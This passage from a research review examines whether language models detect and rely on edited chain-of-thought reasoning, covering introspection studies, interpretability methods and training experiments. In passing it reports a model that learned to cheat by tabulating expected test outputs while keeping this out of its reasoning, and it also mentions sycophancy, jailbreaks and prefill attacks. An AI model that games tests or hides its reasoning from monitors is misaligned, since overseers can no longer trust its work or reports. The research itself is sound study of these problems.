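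Qwen3-235B was the most accurate of the twelve models on code, at 71 percent, so it could often work out the result without the record. Its low score after edits may reflect good judgement, but the score can't show this, because it measures only whether the answer matched the edited record. A correct answer and a mistaken one get the same mark if neither matches.

A programmer looking for a bug may have a legitimate reason to make such an edit, to see what would happen if y were 7 at that point, and then 14 is the right answer. The stronger prompts come close to this request, since they include an instruction to give the record priority. With those prompts, Qwen3-235B still followed the edited record only about 16 percent of the time. That looks like a failure to follow instructions, unlike its behaviour under the standard prompt.

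### Can models recognise text they did not write?

If an edit isn't labeled, the model has to infer where it came from, and may not even notice that the words are not its own. Without a warning, the models tested by Napa and colleagues detected edits at chance level. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous one, detection fell well below chance, even with a warning. The false line in the pencil chain is roughly this kind of edit.

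Models do better when the inserted text is obviously out of place. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to name the word that came to mind as they read a sentence, but forced the response to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, they typically called it an accident. He then added the internal activity pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check a record of what it was about to say, although Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable.

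G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and began its response with "Haggis is". The model could report that somebody had supplied the opening, but it stopped reporting this when they replaced its stored processing of the original request with its processing of a request to describe haggis. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated a related experiment by Lindsey, in which the researcher adds a concept to the model's internal activity without inserting any text. Large open-weight models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably name the concept.

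More realistic insertions are harder to recognise. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted passages arguing against a model's usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of them, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. These figures understate its ability, since it identified 95 percent of the altered reasoning with the most helpful prompting tested.

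Recognising an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. When Wang and colleagues altered the reasoning, Claude returned to its usual preference in 25 percent of cases while claiming the text was its own. In another 11 percent, it disowned the text but followed it anyway. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model disowned a passage, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it resisted it. Some models were also more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the task had succeeded, confusing quality with authorship.

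Models can also react to an edit without reporting it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) waited for a model to write "the" and each time replaced it with an odd word, such as "canoe". All 19 open-weight models became less certain of their next words afterwards, but fewer than 0.1 percent of replies stated that a word had been substituted. When models did mention the odd word, they usually explained it as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake by the user. What models report also depends on how the question is worded. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that the same models answered differently when asked whether they had intended a response than when asked whether someone had tampered with it.

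### Does the stated source change what models do?

If models can't infer where a piece of text came from, software can label its source. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. He defines the *blind spot* as 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is in its own response to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. A model that gets 40 percent right when the error is in its own response and 80 percent right when it is in the user's message has a blind spot of 50 percent. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 percent.

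The models could therefore correct many errors that they let stand in their own text. But putting an error in the user's message both changes its apparent author and gives the model a new turn in which to respond, so the design can't separate their effects. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without changing the error's apparent author. The effect was also much smaller for errors the models had really made. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

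Naming an author seems to matter much less. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models the same proposed answer and attributed it either to the model itself or to another model. Models rated "their own" answers 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale. Yet in the matched correction test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. It also asked the models to judge the answer, whereas Tsui's models had to interrupt their own text to correct it.

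Labels matter more when they suggest different levels of reliability. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models wrong results for arithmetic problems. All nine adopted the same wrong value more often when it was presented as a tool's output than as a user's statement, and more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is". Trusting a calculator more is reasonable, but the models were responding to an unverified claim about the source. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that deference to a cited source and agreement with a user are partly separate inside models, so training a model to resist one might leave the other in place.

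A second finding from Kawada and Kellis is more troubling for any rule that depends on checking, because a model evidently can check an answer correctly and still not use the result. On logic problems, twelve models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

How much a model should trust a source also depends on how well the model can solve the problem alone. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a slightly wrong value raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, perhaps because it put them close to the right value. On problems they solved alone 76.3 percent of the time, the same kind of value reduced the rate to 22.4 percent. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no rule based only on the source was best for any of the nine arithmetic models.

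### Is "heed authorised edits, check the rest" a usable rule?

Current models can't reliably apply this rule just by reading their own chain of thought. They often miss inserted text, and they can't tell whether an unlabelled edit is a teacher's decision or a mistake. The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, and Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so stronger systems may do better. But even if they recognised every insertion, they would still need to know who made it.

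The rule is easier to apply if the surrounding software handles some of the steps. The software can verify who made an edit and present it in a separate, labelled message instead of disguising it as the model's own reasoning. Where a fixed rule gives the answer, as in adding up rubric scores, a program should apply it. The software can also run checks as a separate step and act on the results itself, instead of relying on the model to use what it found.

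The definition of an authorised edit also needs a limit. A teacher can decide that an explanation deserves no credit, but she can't decide that the function returns 14 when x is 3. If she enters a false claim like that, the model should point out the conflict and ask whether she made a mistake or wants to explore a hypothetical case. Somov and colleagues' format allows only a final answer, so a model can't do this.

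## Evidence from inside the model

Suppose a model's chain of thought contains the slip "20 − 8 = 14 left", and the model answers 22 without comment. If it recalculated the 12 without writing it down, editing the text can't change that number. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the 12 among the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token, and change it there. They first have to define what it means for some activations to represent the number of pencils left.

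### Swapping a quantity between two problems

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out a given algorithm. Atticus Geiger and others set it out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A researcher starts with a simple algorithm whose variables have names. For the pencil problem, it could be:

1. left = pencils at the start − pencils lost
2. new = boxes × pencils per box
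3. answer = left + new

The researcher then proposes a map from these variables to parts of the network. For example, "left" might correspond to a certain group of activations in the tenth layer. (A network processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes its activations from those of the layer before.)

An *interchange intervention* tests the map by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose a second problem has a class that starts with 30 pencils, loses 13 and buys one box of 4, so 17 are left after the loss and the answer is 21. The researcher runs the network on this problem and records the activations that supposedly hold "left". They then run the network on the original problem, overwriting the same activations with the recorded ones. The algorithm predicts that the network will now answer 17 + 10 = 27.

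An answer of 27 would be good evidence for the map, because neither problem has that answer. If the network answered 21, the copied activations probably contained the second problem's final answer. If it still answered 22, the calculation probably didn't use them.

The demand that a model ignore wording and heed quantities now becomes a set of predictions about what happens when "left" is copied into the original problem:

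| Problem that supplies "left" | Its value | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pencil problem in other words | 12 | 22 |
| The pencil problem with 6 lost | 14 | 24 |
| A story about apples with 14 left | 14 | 24 |

The last two predictions are the same because only the quantity should matter, whatever story it came from.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as a measure of how closely an algorithm fits a network, since the fit is rarely perfect for a large network. The score depends on which swaps are used. If half of them come from reworded versions of the same problem, a part of the network that has no effect on the answer will score 50 percent, because those swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

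Researchers can also use these swaps in training. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks to give the answer that the algorithm predicts after each swap.

### Finding the right part of the network

A quantity such as "left" usually doesn't have its own neuron. Suppose two neurons have activations of 7 and 5, and the network uses their sum, 12, as the number of pencils left and their difference, 2, for something unrelated. Copying either neuron's activation from another run would disturb both quantities. To change only the number of pencils left, the researcher should copy the sum from the other run and keep the original difference. If the other run has 14 pencils left, the two activations become 8 and 6.

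*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a real network that had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for example whether the objects in each pair matched. The obvious algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to those two results, but the algorithm fitted the network once they rotated the activations, that is, described them along different axes.

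Nobody knows the right axes in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns them by adjusting the map until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. A high score therefore comes partly from the search, and a more flexible map gives the search more ways to reach one.

### Can any network fit any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main ones are that every layer preserves all the information in the input, that suitable activations in any layer can produce any answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly speaking, such a map can do the arithmetic in place of the network. It can identify both problems from the activations,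 work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network output that answer.

The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also included untrained models. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. With a flexible map, the obvious algorithm achieved perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps, which include rotations, came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

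One reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names missing from its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues build their response on this point. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can fit, but deny that every such fit explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the network does in new cases. For the pencil problem, that means fitting the map on some stories and numbers and testing it on others.

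The other common reply, allowing only linear maps, helps, but a recent result shows that it isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. The sum of 27 and 64 is 91, with a carry, so copying "no carry" from another problem should change the answer to 81. They found a linear map that reliably produced such changes, but it had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. One merely differed between problems with and without a carry, and the other could push the answer up or down by 10.

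Deleting both directions supported this. The model still got 98.8 percent of additions right, compared with 99.1 percent before, so it apparently didn't need them to add. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. A false "pencils left" direction could arise in the same way, from one direction that differs between problems with 12 and 14 pencils left and another that raises the answer by 2.

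A convincing claim about "pencils left" would therefore need evidence that a simple map works on new stories and that the model does worse when the researcher deletes the part in question. The three studies of chains of thought below use other methods and don't meet this standard.

### Predicting the three outcomes

Jia and Mu tried to predict whether Gemma-2-9B would bypass an inserted error silently, repair it visibly or build on it. They trained *probes*, which are small classifiers, on the model's activations from just before, at and just after the altered text.

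Their best probe for silent bypass was right 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for always guessing the most common outcome. A probe that chose among all three outcomes scored 75.3 percent, against the same baseline. For error propagation, the best score was 86.2 percent.

These scores depend heavily on the labels. The three-way probe scored 99.9 percent with Jia and Mu's first labels, which relied on keywords, but 75.0 percent with labels from a judge model on the same activations. The keyword labels had partly followed the type of edit, so the probe could score well by recognising the edit. On 198 continuations labelled by humans, the bypass probe was right 66.7 percent of the time. Always guessing "silent bypass" would have been right 60.6 percent of the time, only 12 fewer continuations.

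The probe may also have learned to recognise which dataset a question came from. The baseline implies that silent bypass made up about 67 percent of the probe's data. If bypass was as common in each dataset as in the full experiment, about half of the data came from GSM8K, where Gemma bypassed nearly every error. By this rough calculation, a probe that could tell only whether a question came from GSM8K would be right about 78 percent of the time, almost as often as the real one. On GSM8K, such a probe would do exactly as well as always guessing "silent bypass", and the real probe also matched that guess on the human-labelled examples. The real probe beat the guess by 21 points on MMLU and did 6 points worse than it on BIG-Bench Hard. Training and testing a probe within a single dataset would show whether it detects anything about how the model handles the error.

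### Trying to change the outcome

If a probe has found activations that cause error propagation, changing them should change what the model does. Jia and Mu tested this with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes. They took the pattern from an error-propagation probe and added or subtracted it at various strengths.

Across 11,556 steered continuations, steering with a single pattern had no more effect than steering with a random one, and none of the 726 silent bypasses changed to another outcome. At the strongest setting, a combination of eight patterns from the three-way probe changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation, or about a quarter, but still hardly affected silent bypass. There were too few visible repairs to draw a conclusion about them.

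A strong push can change an outcome simply by disrupting the model. But another eight patterns, built by a different method, had less effect, so the ones from the probe may have some connection to the cause. Because the sample is small, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 37 percent.

Jia and Mu conclude that their probes show which outcome occurs, but not why. That seems right, because the failure of steering is consistent with two explanations. The probes may have picked up something that merely accompanies the outcome, such as the difficulty of the question. Or they may have found part of the cause, and adding a fixed pattern is too crude a way to change it.

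### How late in the chain does an error matter?

A model can keep giving the same answer while becoming less sure of it, which a test that records only answers will miss. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the change in confidence. They altered one step, deleted the steps after it, and compared the model's score for the right answer with its score for the best wrong one. Let M be the gap between these scores, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. Their measure is

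100 × (M before the edit − M after it) / |M before the edit|.

If the gap falls from 4 to 2, the measure is 50. If it grows from 4 to 5, the measure is −25, which means the edit made the right answer more secure.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems each in school maths, bracket matching and logic puzzles with invented words. They define the *reasoning horizon* as the step where an edit has the largest average effect, leaving out the first step. They report that it lies 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their detailed results don't support such a consistent figure:

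| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Logic | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine results fall between 70 and 85 percent. For two models, the last step of the logic puzzles mattered most, so there was no later point at which errors stopped mattering. The definition also guarantees part of the finding, because the effect must be smaller after its peak.

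Deleting the later steps causes another problem, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If an edit at step 7 has little effect, the model may not rely on step 7, or steps 1 to 6 may already have been enough to determine the answer. An edit at step 2 also removes far more of the chain than one at step 7, so the measure combines the harm from the error and the missing steps. Replacing a step while keeping the rest would help separate the two.

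The result seems to contradict Jia and Mu, who found that early errors did more damage than late ones. But Jia and Mu's models could write more reasoning after the error, whereas Ye and colleagues measured confidence in the answer immediately. A late error may do the most damage when the model has no chance to correct it.

Gemma's results on the logic puzzles were the most surprising. It got 99 percent of them right, yet its average score was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the chain made the right answer more secure. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the written reasoning interfered with it. This is possible, but deleting the later steps might have had the same effect even if no error had been introduced. The score was apparently negative even at Gemma's horizon, at −22.9, so the horizon here marks the step where corruption helped least rather than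 the step the model relied on most.

The same study shows why finding a quantity inside a model isn't enough to conclude that the model uses it. In the bracket task, a probe read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82 percent accuracy, but Gemma got none of the problems right. With so few kinds of bracket to choose from, even guessing should score above zero, so the scoring may not have recognised the format of Gemma's answers. Similarly, finding a 12 in a model's activations after "14 left" wouldn't show that its answer came from the 12.

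### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought first. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One feature in their examples responds to academic terms about cultural heritage. Their test has four steps:

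1. Get an answer without a chain of thought, then another with one, and keep the question only if the answers agree.
2. Find the features that are active in both runs at the point where the model answers.
3. Remove these shared features from the run without a chain.
4. Measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

They call the model more faithful if the probability falls further. Removing shared features had a large effect in many cases, while removing an equal number of other active features had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, the probability fell by 0.92 on average across layers, compared with 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions.

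The number of shared features poorly predicted how much removing them changed the answer. Among answers with above-median overlap, 54 percent also had an above-median effect, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Some shared features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning, so a person reading the text would have missed them.

Comparisons between tasks need care, because a probability can't fall by more than its starting value. On GSM8K, the average falls were only 0.04 to 0.17. Models often can't solve these problems without writing out the steps, so their direct answers probably started with low probabilities.

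The more serious problem is that the test doesn't show whether the model used its chain. Even if the reasoning were post hoc, the features behind the answer would probably be active in both runs, and removing them would make the answer less probable, so the model would count as faithful. Wang and colleagues also removed the shared features from the run with a chain and found similarly large effects. But the model could still see the question in that run, so the features could have come from the question instead of the chain. The test also includes only questions where both runs give the same answer. This excludes the clearest examples of reliance, where writing the chain changed the answer.

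According to Wang and colleagues, *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) did roughly the reverse, copying features from a run with a chain of thought into one without and measuring how much more likely the right answer became. This is closer to an interchange intervention. Copying features tests whether they are enough to affect the answer, while removing them tests whether the answer depends on them.

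### Did the model recalculate, or did it already know?

Suppose a model reads "14 left", writes that 10 pencils are new, and answers 22 rather than 24. An interchange intervention could help show whether it recalculated the number left as 12 or had already settled on 22.

Suppose a researcher finds the activations that hold "left" and changes their value to 17 just before the final addition. The answer should change to 27 if the model recalculates, but stay at 22 if the model had already settled on that answer. To test whether a model that recalculated also used its chain, the researcher can replace the activations at the words "10 are new" with those from a run where 15 are new, leaving the activations at the question unchanged. If the answer becomes 12 + 15 = 27, the model took the 10 from its chain. If the answer stays at 22, the model may have worked out the 10 from the question as well.

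Neither result would be conclusive by itself. An unchanged answer might only mean that the researcher changed the wrong activations. Checking first that the same swap works on unedited chains would reduce that risk. A changed answer might come from a false match like the one for the carried 1, a risk the researcher could reduce by deleting the activations.

The two explanations could both be true. Jia and Mu describe 2024 work in which Dutta and colleagues found that models use a shortcut and follow the written steps at the same time, with the two routes converging in later layers. If so, the useful question is how much each route contributes to the answer, and a swap that changes the answer only some of the time would help answer it.

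Researchers have made some progress on individual cases with Anthropic's circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another as a model responds to a single prompt. Jia and Mu write that it can distinguish real computation from rationalisation. But it takes so much work that researchers have applied it only to small numbers of examples. None of the three studies above ran the swap on a chain with an inserted error, and none used a model with more than about nine billion parameters. Running the swap on such a chain looks feasible, but these studies don't yet show that it can tell the two kinds of silent bypass apart.

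## Training experiments

Researchers have also tried to train how a model responds to edits, but their methods have opposite aims. Suppose the pencil chain is edited to read "20 − 8 = 14 left". Some methods penalise the model if it still answers 22, while others reward it only if it does.

### Penalising an unchanged answer

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, train a model to change its answer when somebody breaks its reasoning. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, repeats these steps:

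1. The model reads a question X and writes a chain of thought T and an answer Y.
2. The ordinary loss is −log p(correct answer | T, X), which is large if the model gives the correct answer little probability.
3. A small second network, the editor, makes one to three changes to the chain, such as turning a plus into a minus. The result is an altered chain, T′.
4. A checking program confirms that T was valid and T′ is not. Otherwise, training uses only the ordinary loss for this example.
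5. The model computes its answer probabilities again, directly after T′.
6. The total loss is the ordinary loss minus λ·KL(p(Y|T,X) ‖ p(Y|T′,X)), and the model's parameters change to make this total smaller.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the answer probabilities have moved. If the model was almost certain of 22 before the edit, the divergence is about −ln p′, where p′ is the probability of 22 afterwards. That is 0.69 if p′ is 50 percent and 4.6 if p′ is 1 percent. The divergence is the same whether the lost probability goes to 24, the answer that follows from the error, or to 19, an unrelated answer. The model also has to answer directly after the altered chain, so it cannot write a correction first.

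Akter and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of correctly answered questions on which a breaking edit changed the answer. For Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, sensitivity was 22.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1 percent with the new term, while accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.5 percent. Their breakdown by type of edit averages about 80 percent, so the 85.1 percent figure is uncertain, but the rise is large either way. After training only on edits to arithmetic operators, the model also became more sensitive to swapped comparison signs, changing its answer in 71.4 percent of cases, compared with 12.3 percent for the ordinary model.

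In Akter and colleagues' main example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each, so she has 12 dollars left. The altered chain reads "20 + 8 = 12 dollars". The ordinary model still answers 12, and the specially trained one answers 28. Akter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model ignored the step, but that step also contains the result 12, so the model may have taken its answer from there. The trained model followed the plus sign, even though the written result and the story both give 12. This is a success by the standard of reliance, but 28 is the wrong answer to the problem.

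The trained model also did better on a separate test of harmless rewording. The share of correct answers that stayed correct after rewording rose from 65.8 to 86.2 percent on medical questions, and from 78.2 to 94.3 percent on questions that combine facts from several documents. The loss has no term for rewording, so this improvement was a side effect. The result suggests that a model can become more sensitive to broken logic without becoming fragile in general. It doesn't show that the model can recover from errors, because the sensitivity score counts every recovery as a failure.

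The method also allows a shortcut, because the checking program accepts only edits that break the chain. A model could score perfectly by detecting the error and then giving any answer except the right one. Akter and colleagues worried about gaming. A fixed set of operator swaps produced a sensitivity of 71.3 percent, and they treat the higher score with the learned editor as a sign that the model really depends on the reasoning. But a model using this shortcut would also get the higher score.

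Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) work against recovery more directly in *LIFT*. They replace one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measure how much less likely its original answer has become. They then train only on the continuations that the replacement disrupted. Where it had little effect, they explain, the model has typically ignored the replacement or corrected itself. To make recovery less likely, they also increase the randomness of the continuations, slightly for Mistral-7B and much more for the two Qwen3 models.

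Training increased this measure of reliance for all three models on all three datasets. On GSM8K, replacing a step made Qwen3-8B's original answer about 3.8 times less likely on average, compared with 1.8 times for a model trained only on final answers. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B scored 41 percent on GSM8K against 50 percent for the comparison model, and the error ranges don't overlap. Their training data are also inconsistent. When a replacement has a strong enough effect, they add the correct answer to the end of the disrupted reasoning and train on that too, which teaches the model to give an answer that its reasoning made less likely.

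### Rewarding recovery

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) rewarded the opposite behaviour in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They had GPT-4o-mini write a first step for competition maths problems, with one subtle error in each step, and placed it at the start of Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Some errors were in calculation, such as a flipped sign, and others were in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. They prompted the model to correct any errors it noticed. The model then finished the solution and received a reward of 1 for exactly the right answer and −1 for anything else. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same way without the flawed steps.

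| Training | Correct, ordinary start | Correct, flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| No flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training on both kinds of error raised the score by five points compared with training without them, and did not reduce performance on ordinary problems. But each test had only 100 problems, so the gain is five answers. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be nearly six points. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions, although they call the improvement substantial in their abstract. The evidence that ordinary training made the model *more* vulnerable is a difference of one answer, 19 against 20.

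On a less favourable reading of the table, training on errors may have undone only part of the damage that ordinary training did to recovery. The untrained model kept about 65 percent of its ordinary accuracy after a flawed start, compared with 59 percent for the model trained on both kinds of error and 46 percent for the one trained without flawed steps. This reading assumes that the two sets of problems are equally hard, and it too is uncertain because there are so few problems.

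The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it silently bypasses an error or visibly repairs it. A model trained this way might recover more often without mentioning the error. Amjith and colleagues tried using a judge model to give partial credit for intermediate steps, but dropped it after accuracy reached only 31 percent, compared with 34 percent under the simple reward.

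In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to safety. They begin the model's response to a harmful request with unsafe reasoning, and its response to a harmless request with reasoning towards a refusal, and they reward the model for overriding these openings.

Reinforcement learning without planted errors can also improve recovery. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after it learned to use software tools over several turns. Given the same 191 histories containing a failed tool call, the trained model corrected the call 41.4 percent of the time and the original model 27.2 percent. However, a failed call is easier to notice than a false line in a chain of thought because it usually produces an error message.

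### Why copied corrections didn't help

An approach that takes less compute is to show the model examples of corrections and have it imitate them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In 20 percent of the training solutions, the researchers inserted one to four errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error.

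Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. To find out why the gains were so small, Wu and colleagues compared how often the models flagged errors from the program that had made the training errors and errors from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94 percent of the program's errors but only 8 percent of the copy's. On multiplication, Gemma-3 flagged 83 percent of the program's errors and 20 percent of the copy's.

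The evidence from multiplication doesn't fit the explanation that the artificial errors were unrealistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in the solution. At least 95 percent of the natural errors appeared word for word among the artificial ones. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain the failure either, because the method also failed on Sudoku, where moves are easy to check.

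They conclude that the deciding factor is where an error occurs. A model makes its own mistakes where it rates the wrong step as likely. A model that predicts 12 after "20 − 8 =" probably gives an artificial 14 a low probability, and it may learn to use that low probability as its cue that a step is wrong. If the model wrote 14 because it predicted 14, that cue is missing. Qwen2.5's results on multiplication fit this account. It flagged 78 percent of natural errors but corrected only 40 percent, and when it flagged an error without fixing it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

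This strengthens the earlier suspicion that inserted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, although the models were tiny and the tasks narrow. It is also a reason to prefer reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise on its own mistakes. Amjith and colleagues' method has only part of this advantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote the errors.

### Blocking the shortcut from question to answer

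A model can also learn to depend on its reasoning without anybody inserting errors. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley try to make information from the question reach the answer through the chain of thought. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Their four methods leave the responses and scores alone and alter only the update:

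- *Update mask*: while computing the update, the answer's tokens can't draw on the question's tokens directly.
- *Gradient mask*: the answer can still draw on the question, but the update doesn't strengthen that direct link.
- *CoT Gradient*: only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- *FACT*: the method disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in a harmful direction, and the model learns to cope with the disturbance.

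They tried all four methods on arithmetic problems with a hint of the form "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. All four methods made the model mention the hint much more often. The model trained with CoT Gradient also resisted wrong hints better.

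A hint mentioned in the chain could still have no effect on the answer, so Jia, Benton and Easley changed the hint's value either in the question or in the chain and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the value in the question increasingly outweighed the value in the chain. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, the value in the chain affected the answer at least about as much as the value in the question.

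In another task, a model repaired faulty programs and earned reward for passing tests it could see. Under every training method, it learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the table almost never appeared in the chain of thought. It appeared much more often after training with the other three methods, so a monitor would have had a better chance of catching the cheating.

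The most useful test is probably the one in which a seven-billion-parameter model trained on maths without hints, then received wrong hints at test time. With CoT Gradient, the model followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model and was equally accurate when given no hints. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning included the hint's value about 90 percent of the time, while the ordinary model's reasoning mentioned hints less and less as training went on. The two masks needed too much computation to try at this size.

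These methods seem easier to combine with error correction than a sensitivity penalty. They discourage the model from silently going back to the question as it answers, but not from writing "the question says 8, so 12 are left" in its chain of thought. It is unknown whether they would make the model correct errors in its chain of thought more often, because these experiments tested hints and cheating rather than inserted errors.

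### Training for consistency

Other researchers have trained models to ignore changes that shouldn't matter. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own responses. For the pencil problem, the model would answer the plain question, then learn to respond the same way when the user adds "I think it's 25". They trained the model to match either its written response or its internal activations. Both methods reduced sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) equally well in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching responses worked better against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply.

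*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) likewise treats a successful jailbreak as a failure of invariance. The training pairs a direct harmful request, which the model refuses, with a disguised version that should get the same refusal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the network and to attacks that insert text at the start of the model's response. These attacks are closer to editing a chain of thought.

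All this assumes that the response to the plain question is worth copying. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied consistency methods to models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods suppressed some faults, such as reward hacking, but amplified others, especially sycophancy. The study concludes that the effect depends on which behaviours stay stable under the changes used in training, so the methods can strengthen a fault that a model already shows consistently.

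Training only on pairs that should get the same response also doesn't teach a model when its response should differ. If the user writes "Sorry, they lost 6", the answer has to change. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise a broader goal that covers both cases. They call it *self-consistency*, meaning the relationships between a model's responses to related inputs. Their basic score is 0 if the responses have the required relationship and −1 if they don't. For a harmless change g, the requirement is f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and x is the original input. For a change that should affect the answer, it is f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change in the answer. In the pencil problem, if g reduces the loss from 8 to 6, g′ adds 2 to the answer.

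This is more exact than a term that rewards any change, because it would accept a change from 22 to 24 and reject one from 22 to 19. Pres and colleagues also apply the idea to written reasoning. If a model writes that a particular fact is decisive, an experimenter can change that fact in the question and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Because the question itself has changed, the model doesn't have to give a wrong answer to follow its reasoning.

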